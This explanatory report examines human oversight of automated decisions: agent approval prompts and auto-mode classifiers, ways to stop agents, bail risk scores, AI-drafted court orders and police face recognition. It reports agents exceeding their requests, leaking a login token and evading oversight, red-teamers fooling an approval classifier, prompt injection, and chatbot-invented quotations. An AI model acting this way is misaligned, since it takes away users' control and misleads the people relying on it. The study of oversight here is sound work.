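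Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain that fall, but it can't explain why they missed about 83 per cent near the start. They were working on someone else's code with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer protecting her own database might do better. Still, the early misses are a reason to doubt that showing people fewer prompts will be enough to make them read the rest.

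### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that the way companies build and deploy agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. To judge well, she has to follow the agent's plan, reasoning, choice of tools and results, which arrive faster than she can read them. The paper also argues that agents cause the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, and that users lose track of the current state of the task.

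AI agents add a feedback loop that earlier work on automation didn't have. Developers may use approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train it on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could unintentionally reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

The evidence is uneven. Research on coding agents supports the claim about workload and includes a finding that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of chatbots. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential feedback loop.

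The proposals would change both how agents seek approval and how employers organize review. Before a risky step, an agent could ask the user to record her own decision before it shows its recommendation, or to name the assumption behind her approval. It could also group related changes so that she reviews a complete piece of work instead of 30 fragments. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and stop rewarding volume.

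Another proposal is to separate the roles of user and overseer. The developer who wants the redundancy error fixed by Friday has a reason to approve the database update, so a colleague with no deadline should decide instead. This takes another person's time but doesn't rely on the developer noticing her own bias. It is probably the most useful of these measures for rare, high-stakes actions, but would be impractical for hundreds of small ones.

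Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor the overseers. If someone approves increasingly complex work without taking longer over it, she may have stopped reading it. They acknowledge that people adjust to whatever is measured. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the window open without reading. They also acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

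Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The Claude Code figures fit both views. Experienced users interrupt more, so they have learned something, but they also let the agent do far more of the work without their approval.

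### The developers' case for fewer approvals

Developers agree that constant prompts fail, but conclude that software should answer most of them. Their best argument is that without automated screening, many users would have no screening at all. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and Codex users can switch to a "Full Access" mode that removes the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI to illustrate how automated review saves users time. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the automated reviewer checked the other 720. It rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Answering 720 prompts at 20 seconds each would take four hours. With only three prompts, a user could spend ten minutes on each and still save three and a half hours.

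This saving is worthwhile only if the screening works. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. This is strong evidence against asking inattentive people to approve every command, but the experiment provides little evidence about attentive people.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test, using 52 real actions in which agents at Anthropic had done more than they were asked to. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed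 code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The user could settle that kind of doubt in one sentence, so it may be better for the software to ask her whenever an action is dangerous and her consent is unclear, even if this brings back some prompts. Auto mode instead encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although in February Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight.

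Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that benefit when agents work without interruption. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trębacz and colleagues warn that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review does not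 monitor what the agent does inside the sandbox.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want limits set in advance and automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. The evidence favours software over a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times for routine commands, but it doesn't justify leaving the live database to software. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

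An office that adopts automated screening should also describe it accurately. When a classifier approves a command, no person has made that decision. The developer has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and has the final say only over the agent's access, its plan and anything the software refers to her.

### Four ways to stop an agent

A pause stops the agent from taking its next step and lets it resume later. The pause might not stop work already under way. If the agent has started a recalculation of every claimant's income on a server, that recalculation may keep running while the agent is paused.

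Revoking access removes what the agent needs to act. Users of Claude in Chrome can withdraw permission for a website, and ChatGPT users can clear the saved login for one. For an organisation, the advantage of revocation is that it works from outside the agent. But it covers only the access that somebody remembers to cancel. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. In such a case, the engineer has to cancel the token itself, because removing the agent's permissions would leave it valid.

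A shutdown ends the program, but users can easily mistake other actions for a shutdown. Gemini's side panel has a stop button, but Google warns that a task in its remote browser can continue after the user closes her device. An organisation may also change an agent's settings and assume that the agent has stopped. When an administrator turns off auto mode in Claude Code, running sessions now leave that mode but can keep working with human approval. In earlier versions, running sessions stayed in auto mode until they ended.

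Rollback reverses what the agent has done. This is usually easy for code, because version control keeps earlier copies. OpenAI advises users to save their work there often so that they can undo it in small steps. Live data is harder to roll back, because if the office restores last night's database, it also loses the change of address that a claimant reported this morning. Rollback cannot recall a letter that has already been sent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public platform were irreversible, or 80 in every 10,000.

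If someone restores the records before revoking the agent's access, the agent may change them again. Stopping an update halfway can also do harm. If the developer interrupts it after 180 of 300 records, the program may treat claimants in identical situations differently that night. She can avoid this by running the update as a transaction, which the database applies either completely or not at all, even if she interrupts it.

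### Why many agents are harder to stop

Agents increasingly divide work among themselves. One may start ten others, some of them on different machines. Stopping the first doesn't necessarily stop the rest, and another agent may pick up a task that a stopped one left unfinished.

Even a reliable stop command becomes unreliable in large numbers. If it reaches each agent with probability s, and failures are independent, the chance that it stops all n of them is

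sⁿ

If each of 100 agents can be stopped with 99 per cent reliability, the chance of stopping all of them is 37 per cent, assuming failures are independent. In practice they often are not, since one broken connection could leave a whole group running. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI at first missed one version of the model.

Authorisation also becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates a task to another. The second agent treats the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task nobody asked for can look fully authorised. Claude Code therefore screens the task before delegating it, each action during the work, and the report at the end. The last check only adds a warning to the report.

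Researchers have found that some models may resist or evade oversight, so a stop has to work without the agent's cooperation. One way to do this is to route all agents' access to outside systems through a single gateway that the agents can't change. Closing the gateway would cut off every agent at once, including any that nobody had listed.

### What a stop drill should measure

An office can test its controls by starting harmless agents and ordering staff to stop them, preferably without warning. It should time the whole response, including any wait for someone authorized to give the order.

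The time the slowest agent takes to stop matters more than the average. Suppose 100 agents each take three actions a minute. If 99 of them stop within two minutes, they take at most 594 more actions in total. If the other one runs unnoticed for six hours, it takes 1,080. The drill should therefore count the agents still running and the actions they take after the stop order, using server and network records as well as the agents' own reports.

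Staff should then test whether the revoked passwords still work, look for jobs that the agents left running elsewhere, and time how long it takes to restore the test data. They should note which changes they couldn't reverse. The drill should also show whether staff know who decides when the agents may start again.

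## Judges and AI recommendations

Judges have stronger final decision authority than benefits officials or developers supervising AI agents. The law assigns them the decision, no manager can order them to accept a program's recommendation, and they usually have to give reasons. If a secure right to refuse were enough to make human review work, human review should work in court.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

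When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge soon decides whether he can go home until his trial. She may release him on his promise to return, or set cash bail, a sum he must deposit first. In many places she sees a risk score before deciding. According to Advancing Pretrial, the project behind one such tool, developers search records of earlier cases for facts associated with missed hearings or new arrests, then use those facts to estimate how similar people will behave.

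That tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), it uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violence. The PSA is hardly AI by current standards, but a judge who uses it is in the same position as anyone who receives a machine's advice.

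The scores mean the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own "Decision Making Framework" to turn them into recommendations on release, bail and monitoring. Suppose a county recommends release up to a score of 3 and cash bail from 4. If its officials raise the cut-off by one, everyone who scores 4 is recommended for release instead of cash bail, although their risk hasn't changed. A judge who follows the recommendation therefore accepts both the statisticians' prediction and the officials' view of how much risk is tolerable.

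One case can't show whether the PSA's recommendations are good. PBS Wisconsin followed a man with several misdemeanour charges in Dane County, Wisconsin, whose bail decision a court commissioner called a "close call". The PSA recommended release without conditions, and the commissioner agreed. Two months later the man came to court with his family and had no new offences, but a little more than two months after that he broke his promise.

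### Rules on the judge's last word

The best-known US ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this, along with the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

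Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check a formula the company kept secret, that the score was based on a group's behaviour, and that it took his gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

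The court also required any report with a COMPAS score to include written cautions for the judge, among them that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest it may overrate minority offenders' risk. Cautions are easy to add, but the professionals in the EU hiring and lending study followed a biased AI just as often after a warning.

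The duty to give independent reasons is more demanding for a judge, but it is hard to enforce because a criminal file nearly always contains other grounds for a severe sentence. Loomis's judge said later that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but no one could test this because he had already seen the score. In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

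China's Supreme People's Court set a stricter rule in its December 2022 opinions on judicial AI. AI may not decide in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes, and its results are only for reference. Judges remain responsible for their decisions and may stop using an AI tool at any time. This is clearer than the sentence in China's Framework 2.0 that gives final authority to "humans", because it specifies that judges decide.

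The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. This excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself) adds that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". The high-risk duties don't apply yet, but since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It is debatable whether the ban would cover a European version of the PSA, because the PSA relies mostly on a person's recorded offences.

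UNESCO's voluntary guidelines for courts and tribunals also limit AI to assisting the judge, who makes the decision. The formal position is therefore much the same in very different legal systems, though how judges use AI recommendations in practice may differ from it.

### Recommendations that judges follow, and many they don't

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation to the existing score, advising judges not to require money bail from lower-risk defendants. This let researchers separate the effect of advice from the effect of information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases that received the new advice with cases that didn't, and found that the advice raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

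Judges already had the score, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if they used it only to predict behaviour. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. When someone a judge released commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation in her defence only if she followed it. The benefits official who fears overriding a correct proposal has the same incentive to defer.

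Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance in Kentucky would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 per cent. This is compatible with Albright's finding because Albright measured bail decisions in borderline cases, while Stevenson and Doleac measured releases across a much larger group.

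Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing. Its legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders to other punishments, so the cut-off came from a policy target rather than a judgment about what level of risk was safe. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from the recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reported longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, with no robust fall in reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. There was no net reduction in the prison population, despite explicit instructions that the tool should reduce it, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard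 T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021).

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had a better result after it adopted the PSA in June 2014 and trained its judges and court staff in release standards. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* summarises a study of more than 60,000 people, which found less money bail and more releases, with no rise in missed hearings or new crime. These findings call for caution, partly because Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development, but more because the county changed other policies at the same time, so the score may have contributed little.

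### Why released and detained defendants can't be compared

Evaluating how well a judge decides requires knowing what the people she detained would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

Figures from Utah show why rearrest rates alone can't establish whether judges identify the riskier defendants. Imai and colleagues looked at defendants whom the PSA recommended for release, in cases where the judge hadn't seen the score. Within two years, 9.8 per cent of those the judge released had a new arrest, compared with 14.0 per cent of those given cash bail. But some defendants who couldn't pay bail spent part of the two years in jail, where by the study's definition they couldn't commit a new offence, so 14.0 per cent may understate their risk. Some may also have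 lost their jobs because they were jailed, making a later offence more likely, in which case the figure overstates their risk.

A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem. In Dane County, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received it in only about half of them, chosen effectively at random. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge could "accept or modify or ignore" the recommendation.

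Suppose 2,000 defendants are split at random, so that the judge sees a score for 1,000 of them and no score for the other 1,000. About the same number in each group, S, would behave well if released. Without scores, the judge releases 600 of these S defendants and imposes unnecessary bail on the other S − 600. With scores, she releases 630, and unnecessary bail falls to S − 630. The researchers don't know S, but they can still calculate that the scores spared 30 people unnecessary bail. They can count the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then misbehaves, directly because they see who misbehaved after release.

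### Two trials of the same tool

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. Imai and colleagues later analysed 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where other parts of the process were quite different. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half the cases, the PSA.

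| Share of all cases | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge stricter than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In both Dane County and Utah, seeing the score raised agreement with the tool by about six percentage points. When they disagreed with the tool, the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient, while Utah's judges were much stricter. Even when they saw the score, Utah's judges often overrode the tool, setting cash bail for about 72 per cent of the people it would have released, compared with 80 per cent when they did not see it.

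In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA score did not significantly change the judge's rate of wrong decisions, whether they counted missed hearings, new offences or violent offences. The judge also did not get better at choosing which recommendations to override. If the county had followed the PSA automatically, it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. Letting a large language model decide would also have produced worse results than the judge did.

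These data were interim, and a county where the judge was already fairly accurate may not be typical. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) redistributed the Dane County cases among simulated judges with various biases to test how much the estimated effect depends on which judge receives the score. A court that wants to adopt a tool would therefore do better to run its own trial than to rely on the Dane County result.

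### Do overrides improve decisions?

The most worrying evidence about giving judges the final decision comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. They studied bail decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes the setting. The researchers ran no experiment, but cases reached judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges' releases therefore gave some indication of how the people detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that neither looked better merely by detaining more people.

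Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than overriding cases at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges did better because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

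This seems to contradict the Dane County result, where the judge did better than the tool. Part of the difference probably comes from the tool's strict cut-off. Dane County's framework recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent of the cases decided without a score, while the judge imposed it in 25.2 per cent. A tool with a strict cut-off will recommend bail for many people who would have behaved, even if it ranks defendants by risk quite well. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate constant. A county can correct a cut-off that is too strict without changing how its judges decide, but it is harder to correct judges' poor choices about which cases to override.

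A judge who never overrides AI recommendations has only nominal final authority. But if she is like most judges in the study, each time she overrides one, she is likely to detain someone who would have behaved or release someone who won't.

Overrides can also introduce bias. Albright (2019), cited in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Following the tool would not fully solve this, because in Virginia the scores themselves showed racial disparities. Public scrutiny is not a complete answer either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned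 to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Taking discretion away from the weaker 90 per cent would threaten judicial independence and require ranking judges, which few courts have the data to do. A milder step is to ask a judge who overrides the tool to name the fact that its score leaves out. If the tool uses only age and criminal history, "He has just started treatment for his addiction" would be a good answer, but "He has a long record" would not, because the score already counts it. The judge would also have to give a short reason when she follows the tool. Otherwise, overriding it would always take more work than agreeing, which would discourage her from doing so.

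### What a prediction leaves out

Judges can fairly reply to some of this evidence that predicting rearrest is only part of their job. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants even though young people reoffend more. Those overrides were mistakes if judged only by reoffending. But courts have long given young people milder sentences because they regard them as less to blame, so a judge who understood the risk perfectly could still have made the same decision.

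The Wisconsin justices similarly noted in *Loomis* that sentences also serve to punish, deter and rehabilitate, and that COMPAS was not designed for all of those aims. The sentence someone deserves may be longer or shorter than his risk of reoffending would suggest.

Even where the only aim is to prevent crime, a risk score answers the wrong question. It estimates what a defendant will do if released, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants into four types:

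- safe: no new offence either way
- preventable: an offence only if released
- hopeless: an offence either way
- backlash: an offence only if the judge imposes cash bail

Suppose two defendants each have a 30 per cent chance of a new offence if released. Cash bail would cut the first man's chance to 5 per cent and leave the second man's unchanged. In a simplified version of the researchers' approach, bail is worthwhile when

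(r₀ − r₁) × H > B

where r₀ is the risk on release, r₁ the risk under bail, H the harm of an offence and B the harm of bail itself. If an offence counts as 10 and bail as 2, bail is justified for the first man (0.25 × 10 = 2.5) but not for the second (0). A risk score gives both men the same number. The full approach also allows a court to count it as an extra harm when someone it put under bail would have behaved anyway.

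When Imai and colleagues applied this method to the Utah trial, whether the PSA had helped depended on the values they chose. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the score, because the score led judges to impose bail less often. Someone who thinks a few weeks in jail does little harm could look at the same data and prefer that judges decide without the score. So far the method is only an evaluation tool, because nobody has built a triage score for courts to use.

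But this reply can excuse too much, because a judge who has misjudged a defendant can always say afterwards that she had another aim. The reply is much stronger for sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider punishment and blame, than for bail, where the legal question is mostly whether the defendant will return and whether he is dangerous. It also can't justify overrides that look random, because a judge who consistently pursued another aim should produce a pattern, as Virginia's judges did with young defendants.

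### Court orders that a chatbot helped to write

A judge who sees a risk score knows it is a machine's advice, but text written by generative AI can enter a judgment without her noticing. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools, and the order named the wrong parties and quoted words that weren't in the law.

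Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. In New Jersey an intern had used ChatGPT, and in Mississippi a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both drafts went out before the usual checks. The judges had full authority over the rulings but did not know what they were approving.

A judge can have the same trouble with a party's draft. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because the order relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

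Current guidance mainly tells judges to check AI output. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, also from July 2025, warns judges against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and asks them to verify anything AI produces. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. However, in a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of responding judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used AI tools at work, but only 9 per cent had received guidelines or training from their organisation.

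Checking the citations in an AI draft will reveal invented cases, but not that the draft leaves out the best argument for the losing side. A judge who starts from a fluent draft may never think of that argument herself.

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in judgment T-323 of 2024. The judge, in Cartagena, had ruled on whether a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging fees, and had included ChatGPT's answers to his questions in the judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he used the chatbot. It held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, that judges must disclose and verify their use of it, and that the judiciary needed guidelines, which followed that December.

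Whether the judge decided before consulting AI is a more useful test than whether a person signed the decision. The test resembles the experiments in which people relied less on advice if they had to decide first. Outsiders can't easily check the order, since only the judge and her staff know when they opened the chatbot. A court could make it checkable by keeping a dated note of the judge's provisional decision, written before anyone in her office asks an AI tool for a draft.

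### Warnings for judges who depart from similar cases

The Chinese opinions of 2022 that reserve decisions to judges also encourage software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. Courts in Jiangsu province were already using such a system. It compares a judge's proposed outcome with earlier cases and flags large differences, which can also alert senior judges to the case. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges who rejected an AI recommendation had to explain why in writing. If that was the practice, the right to stop using AI at any time, which the opinions announced five months later, would have been weaker than it appears.

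There are good reasons for such warnings. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get similar sentences, and an unusual judgment may be a sign of carelessness or bribery. A judge may also not know that her colleagues decide such cases differently, and would want to be told.

If an alert that a sentence departs from earlier cases also reaches the people who assess the judge's work, it not only informs her but gives her a reason to avoid it. She can keep the sentence and write an explanation for her superiors, or change it by a few months and hear no more about it. If she changes it, the official record will still show a free decision, because no one overruled her.

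Software that flags unusual sentences could also distort the standard it uses to judge them. Suppose sentences for a type of fraud usually fall between 18 and 30 months, and the software flags anything outside that range. A judge who thinks 34 months is right chooses 30 to avoid the alert, and another raises 15 months to 18. If the software sets next year's range by what most judges have recently done, the range will narrow, and it will flag sentences it would have accepted the year before. The judges will look more consistent, but partly because they are following each other's reactions to the software.

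A court could keep most of the benefit by showing the comparison only to the judge, after she has written her decision and reasons. It could also leave alerts out of her performance assessment. Senior judges could examine a random sample of unflagged judgments too, since a judgment that matches many earlier ones may repeat their mistake. Supervisors looking for corruption would lose a quick way to find suspicious cases, though an appeal court could still see every judgment that a party challenged.

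## Police officers and AI matches

A police officer who gets an alert from a face recognition camera has only seconds to decide whether to stop someone walking past, whereas a judge can read the file before deciding. British police forces and the Home Office, the interior ministry, present the officer's check as a protection against the software's mistakes. How well it protects people depends on how often the software is wrong and whether officers can tell when it is.

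### From a face to an arrest

The software turns the features of a face in an image into a set of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for every face in a reference set and gives each pair a similarity score. The score isn't a probability, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance that two images show the same person. Thresholds aren't comparable between different companies' software.

In live face recognition, the reference set is a watchlist of people the police want to find, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026) explains. If a passer-by's score reaches the threshold, officers get an alert. One of them compares the person with the watchlist photo and decides whether to stop them, and an arrest may follow within minutes.

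In retrospective face recognition, an investigator uploads an image, such as a still from a shop's security camera, and searches a large database. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, ranked by score. Without a score threshold, it returns candidates for almost any usable image, even if the person isn't in the database. An operator compares the faces, and a detective should look for other evidence before arresting anyone.

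### When one alert in five is right

Suppose 60,000 people walk past a police camera in a day, and three of them are on the watchlist. The software detects a wanted person nine times out of ten and gives one false alert for every 6,000 faces.

true alerts = 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

false alerts = 60,000 / 6,000 = 10

share of alerts that are right = 2.7 / 12.7 = 21 per cent

Almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist, so only roughly one alert in five is right, even though the software wrongly flags just one face in 6,000. If 30 wanted people had walked past instead of three, 73 per cent of the alerts would have been right.

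These rates are close to those in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), conducted for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. The study tested NEC's NeoFace software, which London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police used. In summer 2022, recruits walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and researchers later replayed the video at several thresholds. The table applies the results to the same crowd and a watchlist of 10,000 images.

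| Threshold | Wanted people detected | False alerts per 60,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Fewer than 3 |
| 0.62 | 82% | Fewer than 3 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 8 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 16 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 39 |

When the researchers loosened the settings for finding a face in the video, detection at a threshold of 0.60 rose to 89 per cent and false alerts rose to 10. At 0.56, only about one alert in 15 would be correct. The size of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the false alert rate at 0.60 falls to about one in 60,000, and the chance of detecting anyone on the list stays the same. A senior officer who removes old or minor cases from the list may prevent more wrong stops than the officers on the street.

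Lower thresholds also spread the errors unequally. At 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 recruits, 22 of them Black, although Black recruits made only 29 per cent of the passes. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above, where the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. But at 0.60 the software falsely matched only seven people, none of them White, and seven people are too few to show that the groups face equal risk.

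The Met's own figures look much better than the example's. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* puts them at 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces, or about one in 250,000. At that rate, about nine in ten alerts in the example would be right. A higher threshold could explain much of the difference. But the police compile these figures themselves, and they can count an alert as false only if someone discovers the mistake.

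### The threshold on the Police National Database

The Police National Database (PND) holds about 19 million custody photos. Police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the PND's algorithm, made by Cognitec, on a smaller database. Some searches were for people in that database and others were for people who weren't, so any match in the second group was false.

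| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, if not in the database | False match, Black women | False match, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

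At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches without a result. That number is a poor measure of what the forces lost, because it includes false matches as well as correct ones. In the NPL test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven of every 100 correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were worthless. But the test used mostly clear photos. A blurred still from a security camera gets a lower score even when compared with a photo of the right person, so real investigations could lose more good leads, and the forces may have been right to worry.

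The test probably understates the number of false matches too. Its database had about 180,000 images, roughly a hundredth of the PND's total, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. If false matches rise in proportion to database size, as Mansfield assumes for watchlists, a rate of 0.2 per cent could become about 20 per cent. The actual figure may be quite different, because the PND has a different mix of people and some appear several times.

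The Home Office and police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office claims in its summary that, at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. Going by the NPL test, that would put the threshold at about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the false match rate for Black women in the test was already about 100 times the rate for White women.

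A false match in such a search harms someone whose custody photo is in the database, perhaps from an arrest that led to no charge. The operator sees only the candidates, so she can't tell how many innocent people a different threshold would have left out. The police chiefs had already made part of the decision by choosing the threshold.

The Home Office received draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to *Police*, the policing minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, about 20 months after the Home Office received the draft findings. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says tests have shown it to be free of bias. Forces can start using it in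 2027.

### British law after two court cases

Britain still has no statute specifically on police face recognition. In 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal found that the force's use of live face recognition cameras breached privacy rights. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, the main reason was that the force had too few limits on where it could use the cameras and whom it could put on watchlists.

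Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, brought a similar case against the Met's 2024 policy. The High Court ruled against them in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of The Metropolis* (2026). Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports that the judges held that the policy's clear criteria stopped individual officers from acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". The judges left room for a future discrimination claim with proper evidence, since the claimants' lawyers had only "faintly asserted" one. Thompson said he would appeal.

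The police won, but the court only had to decide whether their policy was clear and foreseeable enough, and a policy can meet that test while relying on officers who are bad at comparing faces. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.

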